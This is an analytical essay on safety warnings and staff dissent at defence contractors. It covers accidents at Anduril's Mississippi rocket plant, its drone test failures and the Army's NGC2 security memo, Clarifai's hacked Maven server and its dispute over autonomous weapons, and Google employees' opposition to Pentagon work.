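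Anduril declined to answer WIRED's questions about specific incidents. Spokesperson Shannon Prior said some of the claims were "inaccurate or misleading" and that the reporters had relied heavily on former employees while leaving out the company's perspective. She didn't say which claims she meant. Anduril had the questions before publication, so it could have supplied at least some of that perspective.

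### One building and an impossible date

Anduril started making rocket motors because it couldn't buy them. According to its chief executive Brian Schimpf, a traditional supplier quoted a backlog of 24 months and said it wouldn't take the order anyway. In mid-2023 Anduril bought Adranos, a start-up with a new propellant recipe and a site in McHenry, Mississippi. A solid rocket motor is essentially a casing packed with rubbery propellant that can't be shut off once lit.

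Workers at McHenry made sample motors in an existing building called Geisler while construction crews put up a second one, Roberto, for mass production. Two larger makers, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, spread the steps of propellant production over several buildings, but Anduril planned to do them all in Roberto, which was expected to produce more motors sooner. A former employee told WIRED that "one incident could take out the entire operation".

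Anduril was giving up some of the distance between buildings, which is a design measure, the kind of protection the military ranks highest. Roberto's thick blast walls may make up for part of that loss. How much depends on the amount of propellant in the building at once and where people stand, and neither is public.

In late March 2025 the site's leaders discussed finishing Roberto's first testable motor around August, but two people told WIRED that the plan left no time to get the machines running and producing consistent results. The builders handed over the keys on 1 July, and the first inert motors, which contain no explosive, were due three days later. Making a motor in Roberto would take 28 days, so if WIRED's two sources are right, the team was certain to miss that deadline even if every machine worked.

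The company was more optimistic in public. It announced the plant's opening in August 2025 and expected to be making around 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026 (Cushman, *Anduril RMS opens SRM production facility in Mississippi*). People who attended the ribbon-cutting told WIRED that many tools were still in crates behind black curtains and that about half of the necessary equipment was working. In October, Anduril missed another deadline, for six inert motors.

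### The igniter burn

In early 2025 a young engineer at McHenry was assembling one of Anduril's first electrical igniters, which workers called a "white hot", when it misfired and burned his right hand. He had previously worked for an outdoor gear company. His team hadn't required a safety shield or done a job safety analysis, which breaks a task into steps and identifies what could go wrong at each one. He was wearing rubber gloves with no fire rating. His boss drove him to a hospital, according to one person, and he returned to work after about six weeks. In photos from a year later, his hand seems to have healed well.

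Investigators told employees that schedule pressure may have contributed to the accident. Three people familiar with the findings confirmed this to WIRED, though one of them disputes that it was a significant cause. A team might well skip the safety analysis because it was hurried, or because it had little experience of igniters. More time would fix the first problem but not the second, which calls for an experienced supervisor. The investigators' report would presumably show which explanation they favoured, but Anduril hasn't published it.

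Afterwards the company made safety improvements, including more fire-safe gloves. Protective equipment is among the weakest fixes on the military's list. WIRED doesn't describe the other changes, so Anduril may also have redesigned the igniter or the workbench.

WIRED does not report that anyone warned of the igniter beforehand. The analysis would have been the obvious occasion for a warning, because it requires someone to ask about the gloves and the shield before the work starts. On the available evidence, Anduril's managers let the work go ahead without that analysis, rather than overruling anyone's objection to the igniter.

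### Stop buttons that didn't stop

An earlier warning concerned machines that Anduril had bought from a supplier, Coperion, to measure out propellant chemicals automatically. Three people told WIRED that Coperion had long cautioned that its machine hadn't been used for that application. In late July 2025 the machines started oozing, the emergency stop buttons didn't work, and a hardening chemical spread across the floor. The chemical was inert and no one was hurt. Staff from both companies then met daily for weeks to sort out the problem. Coperion declined to comment.

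WIRED reports that Coperion, the supplier, cautioned about using the machine for a new purpose but did not predict that the stop buttons would fail. WIRED doesn't name whoever at Anduril decided to go ahead. Testing the machines with a harmless chemical was the right way to find such a fault, because the same failure with live propellant could have been much worse.

Other precautions were unfinished at the end of 2025. Staff had not finalised standard operating procedures for the whole production line, according to two people. Workers reported emergencies by phone call or on Slack, a messaging service, but mobile phones didn't work behind Roberto's blast walls. One person said that a central alarm would become a priority as soon as Roberto started working with explosive propellant. That timing could leave the first people who handle the propellant without an alarm.

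Earlier that year a maintenance technician had disconnected part of a fairly new machine before turning off the power, blowing aluminium powder onto people's hair and coats. Crews also found radiation leaking through the roof of an X-ray room. WIRED reports no injuries from either.

Anduril had some safety staff at McHenry or was trying to hire them. In an undated job advertisement, *Senior Equipment Safety Engineer, Rocket Motor Systems*, the company sought someone to help ensure that automated equipment was "designed, validated, and operated to the highest safety standards". This engineer would check equipment like the Coperion machines, but it isn't known whether anyone held the job when Anduril chose the machines.

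Established rocket makers have serious accidents too. An explosion hit a Northrop factory in Utah in 2025. OSHA's *US Department of Labor cites Orlando aerospace facility for safety, health failures* (2025) reports that the department proposed $262,000 in penalties against Aerojet Rocketdyne Coleman Aerospace after a fire in December 2024 put two of its employees in hospital and injured others. Nobody at McHenry is known to have been hurt that badly. But a government agency investigated the Aerojet fire and published its conclusions, while the public account of McHenry comes from unnamed workers, so an outsider can't tell from this which plant is safer.

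### Managers who left, and bad news

On 2 July 2025, the day after the keys were handed over, Anduril dismissed McHenry's head of production and had them escorted off the site. A senior manager on the same team resigned minutes later. That autumn the company moved Neil Thurgood, the retired Army general who ran the plant, to a special projects team. More managers left in late 2025, including the new head of production, who had been there only a few months.

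WIRED gives no safety reason for any of these departures, and they could all be the result of a company replacing people who kept missing its deadlines. But the McHenry plant lost two heads of production in about half a year, and a hazard report can be lost when the manager who received it leaves.

People from McHenry and Anduril's drone factory in Atlanta said the mood changed after late 2024, when the company put Burhan Muzaffar, a former Uber executive, in charge of drones and later rocket motors. One person told WIRED that it became difficult to give management "negative feedback without fear of retaliation", and another confirmed this. Dozens of people left the Atlanta factory soon after Muzaffar arrived, including several key engineering leaders.

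This claim bears on internal warnings more than any other in the article, but it is also one of the vaguest. "Negative feedback" could mean a warning about a dangerous machine or a complaint about a new shift pattern. Neither of the two people describes a particular warning or a resulting punishment. Their fear is evidence about what employees were willing to say, but it doesn't establish that Anduril retaliated against anyone.

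### What Matt Grimm may have meant by "paranoia"

Chief operating officer Matt Grimm visited McHenry in the autumn of 2025, after the missed October deadline. A former employee recalls that Grimm kept referring to "paranoia" about safety at the plant. Grimm did not specify what he was concerned about. According to WIRED, the underlying message of the visit was that headquarters wanted Roberto running and was ready to provide whatever that took.

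The account of the remark comes from one person's memory. If Grimm did say it, he could have meant that staff were using safety as an excuse for being late, or that they were applying rules for explosives to a building that had none in it yet. Either complaint might have been fair. He could also have meant that he was tired of hearing about hazards. WIRED doesn't report that he told anyone to skip a precaution or rejected a particular warning, so the remark can't show that he overruled the plant's safety staff.

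Whatever the chief operating officer meant, a technician who hears him call the plant paranoid may hesitate to stop a machine. Grimm responded on X to another detail from the visit, that he had disliked the chicken wings at lunch, and said he didn't recall eating any. WIRED quotes no reply from him about "paranoia".

### "Growing pains", and the company's answer

Anthony Di Stasio, a former Pentagon official who had overseen a $14.3 million grant to the plant, told WIRED he was not concerned or surprised. He called the problems "normal growing pains of trying to rebuild manufacturing in the US". He had privately assumed that mass production would start in 2028, whatever the company announced. He said he had warned Anduril that it would need three to five years to become competitive.

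Di Stasio has seen more such projects than most of Anduril's critics, but he also has a reason to defend a plant he helped to fund. His comments covered construction, management and supply chains, and did not address the missing alarm or the burned hand. His defence also calls the schedule into question, because if an experienced official could tell that the plant would take years, Anduril's executives chose dates that he thought unrealistic. The company's own investigators reportedly thought that schedule pressure may have contributed to an injury.

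Luckey dismissed some of the March article as "whining about … inane stuff", according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026). Trae Stephens, the chairman, said the company was "scaling faster than anyone in this industry" and "fixing problems as we find them". Luckey's description fits some of the details, such as the lunch. Stephens's reply is more substantial, and the new gloves and the weeks of meetings with Coperion support it. But burning someone's hand is a poor way to find a problem that a job safety analysis, which takes only some paperwork, would have found.

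### The explosion of June 2026

On 26 June 2026 a motor exploded on the test stand at McHenry, but no one was hurt. Anduril confirmed the explosion after WIRED asked about it, and said the safety systems had worked as designed and that most of the damage was to the stand. Grimm posted photos of charred equipment on X. He argued that every failed test produces data for a stronger design, and said the company would be "back to test firing rockets within weeks".

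Three people familiar with the work told WIRED they couldn't recall another test at McHenry ending in an explosion in recent years. The company had fired more than 700 motors by August 2025, so if the three remember correctly, explosions there are very rare. Grimm could still be right that rocket makers in general should expect explosions, but one at a site where they are rare deserves more investigation, because something may have changed in the propellant, the design or the workmanship.

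One source thought rebuilding the stand could take up to two months. In the meantime, some of the rocket unit's paid prototype work was on hold. Grimm also said the production facility "remains on schedule", but four people told WIRED that mass production, planned for 1 July 2025, hadn't begun a year later, so he must have been referring to a newer schedule.

None of the insiders knew the cause, and Anduril doesn't appear to have published one since. Without a published cause, outsiders can't check whether the engineers learned anything from losing the motor. The explosion does show that Anduril had kept people out of reach of a motor that might blow up, which is the most important precaution at a test stand.

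### Drone boats dead in the water

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling many machines together. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them to shore.

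Four sailors described the exercise in a routine follow-up report, which The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) made public that November. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reprints a passage in which the sailors complained of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and of misguidance by Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration.

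The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. That doesn't contradict what the sailors wrote, which was mostly about what could happen next time. Stopping may be safest for a malfunctioning boat in open water, but a boat that stops in front of a ship endangers everyone on both vessels.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes at length from a blog post giving the company's own account. Anduril said that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. A software fault had forced crews to tow several vessels, and Anduril said it fixed the fault before testing resumed. If so, the sailors' main demand was met. In Chomsky's account, the company does not answer their charge that its representatives had misguided the military. That charge is more serious, because crews can't work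 around a fault if the company's staff have told them it doesn't exist.

The Pentagon can penalise a supplier for failures of this kind. Reuters (2025) reported in August that the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying control software, after other drone-boat tests went wrong that summer.

### Two crashes in Florida and a fire in Oregon

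In November 2025 an Air Force aircraft released an Altius, a small Anduril drone that can conduct surveillance or carry munitions, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* took both accounts from an Air Force test summary, and Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration happened.

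Prior called these "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that failures were a "natural – and intentional – part of that process". She said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but she gave no results for them. Reuters couldn't determine how many Altius flights had failed, so, as with Shield AI's crashes, it is unclear whether the failures are unusual.

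According to Anduril's blog post, checks at a separate site showed that a software problem made the Altius drone's launch tube recoil unsafely. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. This is a good example of a warning that stopped a test, but it doesn't explain why another Altius fell 8,000 feet.

Nobody seems to have been hurt at Eglin. A crash in Oregon in August 2025 did more damage to its surroundings. An Anvil, a drone that Anduril designed to bring down other drones, started a 22-acre fire. Luckey replied that the fire covered 0.0002 percent of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has more than 200 fires a year, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a machine-generated summary of a talk show. His percentage implies a site of 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon, so he may have counted all the land under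 the range's airspace, or the summary may be wrong. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is more useful because it shows that the military accepts some fires as part of training, though it doesn't show what precautions Anduril took against this one.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

The Army warned about the security of Anduril's software. In 2025 it had awarded Anduril $100 million to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield network meant to give commanders and soldiers shared data and applications. Anduril's partners on the prototype included Microsoft and Palantir, a data software company.

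On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for deciding whether the prototype was secure enough to run, signed a memo that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* also quotes him: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". He couldn't verify that the software itself was secure either. He concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing, so the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

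According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated news summary, any authorised user could reach all the data, and the system kept no log of what users did. A spy with one soldier's password could therefore have read everything, and the Army would have had no record of it. Several applications from outside suppliers also had serious vulnerabilities.

Anduril told Reuters (2025) that the report of the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement may be consistent with the memo, since Chiulli assessed the whole prototype and the outside applications on it, while Palantir answered only for its own platform.

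Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort the problems by urgency. According to Particle.news, he said that engineers had solved most of them within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Garciga is a more credible source than the companies because his staff found the faults, although he also had a program to defend. The public hasn't seen a second assessment by Chiulli.

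On 30 September, before the press had reported the memo, Anduril published an article praising NGC2's performance in a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. The network could have worked well for the soldiers and still been insecure, since a live-fire exercise mainly tests whether data arrives, not who else is reading it. But the article gave no indication that an Army official had called the system "very high risk" that same month.

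Of the warnings about Anduril's products, this one came closest to following the military's procedure for safety hazards. An official responsible for judging the danger rated it in writing under his own name, and his supervisor was accountable for what happened next. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that, after months of testing, the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the network's common data layer. Either the fixes satisfied the Army or it judged the remaining risk worth taking.

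### The case for failing fast

Anduril wrote in its blog post, "We do fail … a lot." It said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that journalists had picked out a handful of setbacks. The argument is that engineers can't find every fault at a desk, so they should test early and push a weapon past its limits to find its faults while it is still cheap to change and before a soldier depends on it. Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that an explosion is better on a test range than on the battlefield.

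Delay also harms people, because a missile held back for one last improvement can't defend a ship. Schimpf told Fortune (2026) that US munitions production and stockpiles were "at a dangerous level". Anduril says an "85 percent solution" now is far better than a perfect one that comes too late, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told its Rhode Island workers much the same in early 2026.

Supporters also cite history. The Daily Wire recounts that the CIA's CORONA spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned usable film, and that early Sidewinder missiles regularly missed their targets. Schimpf compares the criticism to what the rocket company SpaceX went through, and told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty". He may be right about their motives, but they don't affect the test summary from Eglin, which the Air Force wrote.

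These examples show that a weapons program can fail early and still succeed, but they aren't evidence that frequent failure is a good sign, because people remember the programs that eventually worked. Plenty of other weapons kept failing after their early tests until somebody cancelled them. Telling the two kinds apart during development requires looking at what the engineers do after each failure.

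### When a failed test teaches something

A crash is useful if engineers record what happened, work out why, and change the design before flying again. The crash of a Ghost X, a small Anduril helicopter drone, during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025 seems to meet that standard. The drone spun out of control and came down near soldiers, who were close enough to be hit, so this was not a safe way to discover a fault. Anduril traced the problem to a rotor and says it tested a fix, after which soldiers flew the drone successfully in the same exercise. An Army spokesperson later praised the Ghost X's performance but said its power management needed work in extreme cold.

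A former worker in Atlanta told WIRED of pressure to test the Altius constantly, in a makeshift room at the factory, on a farm in Georgia and in the desert in Texas. The worker said the team sometimes ran the next test before processing the data from the last one, and that engineers were getting frustrated because "they can't even learn from the test or take a breath".

If that was common, it undermines the argument for failing fast, which depends on engineers learning from one failure before they risk another. A second flight with the same unexamined fault loses another aircraft and may teach them nothing new. There can be good reasons to fly again immediately, for instance if a test range is booked for only three days or the next flight tests an unrelated part. WIRED says that Atlanta workers had mixed views of the testing, and this complaint comes from one of them. The Altius team also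 manually inspected or tested every system before delivery, which is evidence against carelessness at the factory.

Anduril's own numbers make the complaint plausible. If "thousands" means only 2,000 tests a year, the company runs about eight every working day, or more than one at each of its six sites. Many must be small, but somebody still needs to look at the results of each one.

Anduril changed its designs so often that its written instructions for factory workers also "were struggling to stay current", according to Dirac (2026), which sells Anduril software for writing such instructions and so has an interest in making the old system sound bad. Workers with outdated instructions may be following a procedure for a part that is no longer in the design. More than 100 engineers had been spending about half their time on the instructions. Dirac writes that slowing the design work "was never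 an option".

Some failures also teach a company only what others already know, such as a burned hand showing that rubber gloves don't stop fire. The rocket industry has decades of experience with igniters, and one reason to hire from it is to avoid repeating its accidents. One of WIRED's sources defended the plant by saying that a company won't improve by "doing the same thing you've done for the past 50 years". That argument is fair when applied to a new propellant, but much weaker when applied to the choice of gloves.

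The "85 percent solution" has a similar weakness, because the slogan doesn't specify what is in the missing 15 percent. Hegseth and Anduril use it both for reasonable wartime compromises, such as a drone with less range than the buyer wanted, and for dangerous faults, such as a drone that may fall on the people who launch it.

The defence of failing fast is weakest for products the company has already sold as finished. Anduril described the Altius as battle-ready and had sent hundreds of its drones to Ukraine before the Eglin crashes. It acknowledges that the Altius and the first Ghost struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Four people told Reuters that the early Ghost frustrated Ukrainian soldiers, and one with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain would affect it. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. Anduril says it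 kept engineers alongside Ukrainian units and used what they learned to redesign the Ghost. Britain's defence ministry said in 2025 that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with its newer Altius drones.

The redesign suggests that Anduril can learn from failure, but soldiers were using the first version in a war, and the company could have learned about jamming on a test range instead. Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter whose writer has served in the military, argues that Anduril's problem is incentives, not failure, and that the company is drifting towards the incentives it once criticised in older contractors. The Altius shows how this might happen. The Pentagon announced that it was buying more of them, for up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration at Eglin.

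## Clarifai's hacked server and its dispute over autonomous weapons

Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, began working for the Pentagon in 2017. Amy Liu, a marketing executive, sued in 2018, alleging that Clarifai had dismissed her for insisting that it tell the Pentagon about a hacked server. Liz O'Sullivan resigned in January 2019, the day after chief executive Matt Zeiler told staff that their technology was likely to end up in autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan was director of customer solutions, according to UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, so neither woman was safety staff. Published accounts of the two disputes don't mention any safety staff at Clarifai.

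### Project Maven and Clarifai's part in it

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its first task was to help analyse drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. People label objects in a large set of images, and a model learns from those labels to recognise similar objects. The software can then mark people or vehicles in new footage, so analysts have less searching to do. By December 2017 the project had 150,000 hand-labelled images and expected to have one million the following month.

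Clarifai's contract ran for six months and was worth $7 million, according to SC Media's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project*. Google chose not to renew its separate contract after a staff protest, but Clarifai stayed on the project. Zeiler called the company an active participant in June 2018, and O'Sullivan still listed it among Maven's contractors in March 2019, so its work outlasted the first six months.

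### Liu's account of the hack

Liu's lawsuit became widely known in June 2018, when WIRED reported on it. She gave a redacted copy to Infosecurity Magazine, and *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* quotes from it. Liu alleged that on or about 7 November 2017 Clarifai discovered that someone from Russia, or someone "running an IP address through Russia", had hacked its systems. An intruder anywhere can route traffic through a Russian address, so SC Media's phrase "Russian operatives" goes further than this passage of the lawsuit.

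She also alleged that during the company's investigation somebody "accidentally" (the quotation marks are in the complaint) deleted a binary file, a compiled program, from the server, destroying some of the evidence. If the file was the intruder's program, the investigators lost their best means of finding out what it could do.

Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) reports that WIRED saw an internal incident report, which warned that the attack could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data. Two people told WIRED that Clarifai didn't tell the Pentagon about the attack for at least several weeks.

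### Clarifai's reply

Zeiler responded to WIRED's story the next day in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He wrote that the company had found an "untargeted bot" on an isolated research server, and that an independent security firm helped it determine that the bot "did not access any data, algorithms or code". He added that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure and that the company had notified its customers, including the relevant team at the Department of Defense.

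Clarifai therefore acknowledged an intrusion, and both accounts are consistent with an automated attack from a Russian address. They disagree about what the intruder reached. An early incident report may list everything an intruder could have touched, and a later investigation can narrow that list, so the report and Zeiler's statement could both be honest. But Clarifai hasn't published the security firm's report, and Zeiler's post does not address the allegedly deleted file.

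The evidence that Clarifai delayed telling customers about the hack is stronger than the evidence of damage. Zeiler gave no dates, but he wrote that the company told customers "following a full assessment", which included an external audit. His account is consistent with the delay of several weeks that WIRED's sources described.

Clarifai may have had a legal duty to report the incident sooner. ClearanceJobs' *Project Maven Data Breach Alleged in Civil Suit* (2018) quotes a federal regulation that requires defence contractors to look for evidence of compromise and "rapidly report" cyber incidents to the Pentagon. The duty applies if an incident affects protected defence information, the systems that handle it, or the contractor's ability to provide critical support. The rule may not have covered the server if it was isolated from all government work, and Zeiler described the notice as voluntary.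 But Clarifai made that judgement itself while the Pentagon, according to WIRED's sources, did not know about the incident.

### How Liu lost her job

According to Liu's complaint, Clarifai told her she could either be dismissed immediately or resign with six weeks' pay if she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disclose the hack. The company replied that it had dismissed her for lawful, legitimate business reasons, which it did not specify.

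The text of the agreement isn't public. It could be strong evidence for Liu if it mentioned the hack by name, but many employers ask departing staff to keep all company business confidential, and a general clause like that would also have covered the hack.

Zeiler objected most strongly to the allegations about Clarifai's general counsel, Caroline McCaffery, and said she had initiated the decision to notify customers. This doesn't rule out Liu's account, since McCaffery could have acted after Liu began pressing for a report. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing when Liu first urged disclosure, when the company told the Pentagon, and when managers decided to dismiss her. Only the company and Liu are likely to know all three dates. There is no public report of a ruling or a settlement in the case, so the claim that Clarifai retaliated against Liu remains an allegation.

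### What employees knew about the military work

Clarifai's Maven team began work in a windowless room with covered glass doors, according to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, a 2019 NPR report. O'Sullivan used to walk past and wonder what her colleagues were doing.

Zeiler says he briefed everyone he asked to join before they wrote any code. One employee who worked on the project told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. That person asked for anonymity, fearing retaliation. Former employees said word of the Department of Defense's involvement spread over the following months, and that an email to the team then briefly mentioned Project Maven.

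These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone can learn in a briefing that the job is to detect vehicles in aerial video without learning what happens to a vehicle after the software finds it. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai had "broadly disclosed" the contract to everyone else as a government initiative. That description was accurate but too general to reveal that the work was for a drone program.

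Two employees asked to leave the project, and Clarifai moved them to other work. Neither is known to have suffered for asking. But Zeiler wrote that Maven used the same version of the software that any developer could get, so an engineer who moved to a civilian project might still be improving the software that the Pentagon used.

### The letter of January 2019

On the night of 16 January 2019, O'Sullivan sent Zeiler a letter and copied it to the whole staff. She wrote on behalf of a group of employees, according to *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019). She asked whether their technology would go into weapons, whether Clarifai would tell staff who its customers were, and whether it would check how customers used the product. She also asked Zeiler to sign a public pledge, supported by thousands of AI researchers, against lethal autonomous weapons.

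Zeiler answered at a staff meeting about a week later. O'Sullivan recalls him saying the technology was likely to be used for weapons, "and autonomous weapons at that". She quit the next day.

Zeiler doesn't dispute this. He told NPR that Clarifai would not build missiles, but he said that through its work with the Pentagon and other contractors, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons." O'Sullivan goes slightly further, writing in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019) that he was "totally willing" to sell such technology to the government. Zeiler plainly wasn't objecting to that use, since he also said that countries such as China were already doing this and that the United States needed to catch up.

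### O'Sullivan's reasons, and Zeiler's

O'Sullivan's essay concerns weapons that choose a target and attack it without a person approving each kill. Her example is the Harop, an Israeli drone that looks for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. She gives six reasons for opposing such weapons:

1. Recognition software makes mistakes, often more of them with darker-skinned people, and in a weapon a mistake can kill.
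2. An enemy could hack the weapons and switch them off or turn them around.
3. Programmers often can't explain why a model reached its answer, so nobody could account for a death.
4. A machine has no moral judgement. It can detect an armed person without knowing that someone forced them to carry the gun.
5. Machines act too fast for people to follow, and swarms of them behave unpredictably.
6. Governments that don't have to risk their own soldiers will find it easier to kill.

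She also presents the military's case fairly. Enemies often jam signals, and a remote pilot who loses the video link at the wrong moment is useless, so a drone that needs no link is obviously attractive.

Zeiler's main argument was that accurate software saves lives. He said it would help soldiers carry out their missions and reduce civilian casualties, and that the target would often be a weapons cache or a bridge with nobody nearby. This is a good argument for giving a drone operator better software, but a much weaker one for removing the operator, who could use the same software and still catch some of its mistakes.

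O'Sullivan's first reason is also incomplete. Soldiers misidentify people too, so her argument depends on whether the machine does so more often in the conditions where armies would use it. Neither she nor Zeiler gave an error rate for Clarifai's software.

Her essay overstates the safeguards then in force. She writes that Pentagon policy, despite a loophole, required a "human in the loop" for every decision to kill. KQED quotes the policy as requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could mean less than approving each target.

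She made a stronger case about the position of employees. She wrote that a tech worker had no way to tell whether Maven was only counting objects, as the Pentagon claimed, or was the targeting system for autonomous drones, so she refused to work for any company that took part.

### Who should have decided

Liu's warning was about something that the Pentagon, as Clarifai's customer, arguably had a right to know. If the intruder had reached Maven's data, the Pentagon would have suffered the damage, but Clarifai could have lost its contract by disclosing the hack. The executives who decided when to disclose it therefore had a reason to wait. Outsiders can't tell whether they waited for that reason or only to get the facts right.

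The security firm Clarifai hired investigated independently, but Clarifai still controlled what happened to the findings, including whether to disclose them, as Shield AI did with its law-firm inquiry. Giving a security officer the power to notify customers, with a written deadline for doing so, would have taken that decision away from people whom disclosure might embarrass. Liu would also have had less need to insist on disclosure, and so less reason to fear losing her job over it.

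O'Sullivan's case is a disagreement rather than suppression. She asked a direct question, and the chief executive answered it in front of the staff and repeated the answer to a national broadcaster. She left by choice, and nobody alleges that he punished her. An independent safety officer couldn't have settled whether autonomous weapons are wrong, and it isn't obvious that one should be able to block a company's lawful sale to an elected government.

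Part of her warning was technical, though. A safety team could have measured how often the software mistook one object for another, or how easily someone could tamper with it, and given the results to the Pentagon. Clarifai's server had been hacked little more than a year before she wrote about hacked weapons, although she doesn't mention it. Nobody was assigned to separate the measurable risks from the moral objection, so Zeiler could reject both in one meeting.

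His candour also came late, after Clarifai had been working on Maven for more than a year, and some employees resented the earlier secrecy. If he had been as blunt in 2017, he might have lost some of them sooner, but they would have known what they were building. O'Sullivan told Maldonado that tech executives have more power than tech workers and that legislation was the best way to change things.

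### Clarifai and Maven since 2019

O'Sullivan later co-founded Arthur, which monitors AI models, and then ran Parity, which helps other companies manage the risks of their algorithms, according to The Markup.

Clarifai faced another lawsuit in 2020, over claims that it had harvested facial scans from photos on the dating site OkCupid. According to *Class Action Claims Clarifai ‘Harvested,’ Built Database of OKCupid Users’ Profile Pictures*, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case in 2021 because her court lacked jurisdiction. She did not rule on whether the claims were true. The company was still operating in October 2025, when it settled a patent dispute, according to Patsnap's *Content Aware, LLC v. Clarifai, Inc.*

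Maven has grown far beyond drone video. Its main software is now Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite, radar, drone and intelligence data and identifies possible targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a 2024 contract extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

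In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding, by the end of September, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's AI office, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters story. The head of that office says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that Maven had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

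O'Sullivan was therefore right to suspect that Maven might become a targeting system. Newsmax quotes Palantir as saying that people still select and approve every target. If so, Maven isn't an autonomous weapon by her definition. At 13,000 strikes in 38 days, they would have approved one about every four minutes, day and night. The Pentagon hasn't said how many officers shared the work, so it isn't known how long anyone spent on each strike. It also isn't known whether Maven still contains any of Clarifai's work.

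## Google's staff opposition to military contracts from 2018 to 2026

Google, unlike Clarifai, left Project Maven after its employees protested. Eight years later, Google signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon while hundreds of employees objected. Few of the objectors were safety staff. Most were engineers and researchers who thought the armed forces would misuse a product that worked.

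### The Maven protest and the pledge on weapons

The 2018 protest grew after engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to workers cited in AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. More than 4,000 employees then signed a protest letter, which stated that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". TechRepublic's *Google's AI pact with Pentagon sparks resignations, highlighting leadership disconnect* reports that about a dozen people resigned in May. They complained that senior managers thought a statement and a few listening sessions had dealt with the problem.

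Google defended the work much as Clarifai's chief executive did, saying the software would spare soldiers tedious tasks, make drone surveillance more accurate and help save lives. But management then decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to supply AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

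The pledge was narrower than many protesters might have wanted. It might have allowed Maven itself, since injury isn't the principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in drone video. Still, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year, according to Turner (2026) in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, until he resigned in June 2026. His essay is the most detailed insider account of the later dispute, but it gives only one side and leaves out most of what people told him privately. He tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions of those conversations and should weigh them accordingly.

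### How Google reviews a military contract

Google says it has a consistent process for checking that public-sector contracts comply with its AI Principles and acceptable use policies. The best evidence that this review can stop a project is Google's withdrawal on 11 February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms, in which its entry had been among the successful ones. Records seen by Bloomberg, whose report Turner quotes, refer to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal, but Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

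The review therefore had some power, at least over a project with an obvious military use. But Google left the reviewers' ethical objections out of its official explanation to the Pentagon.

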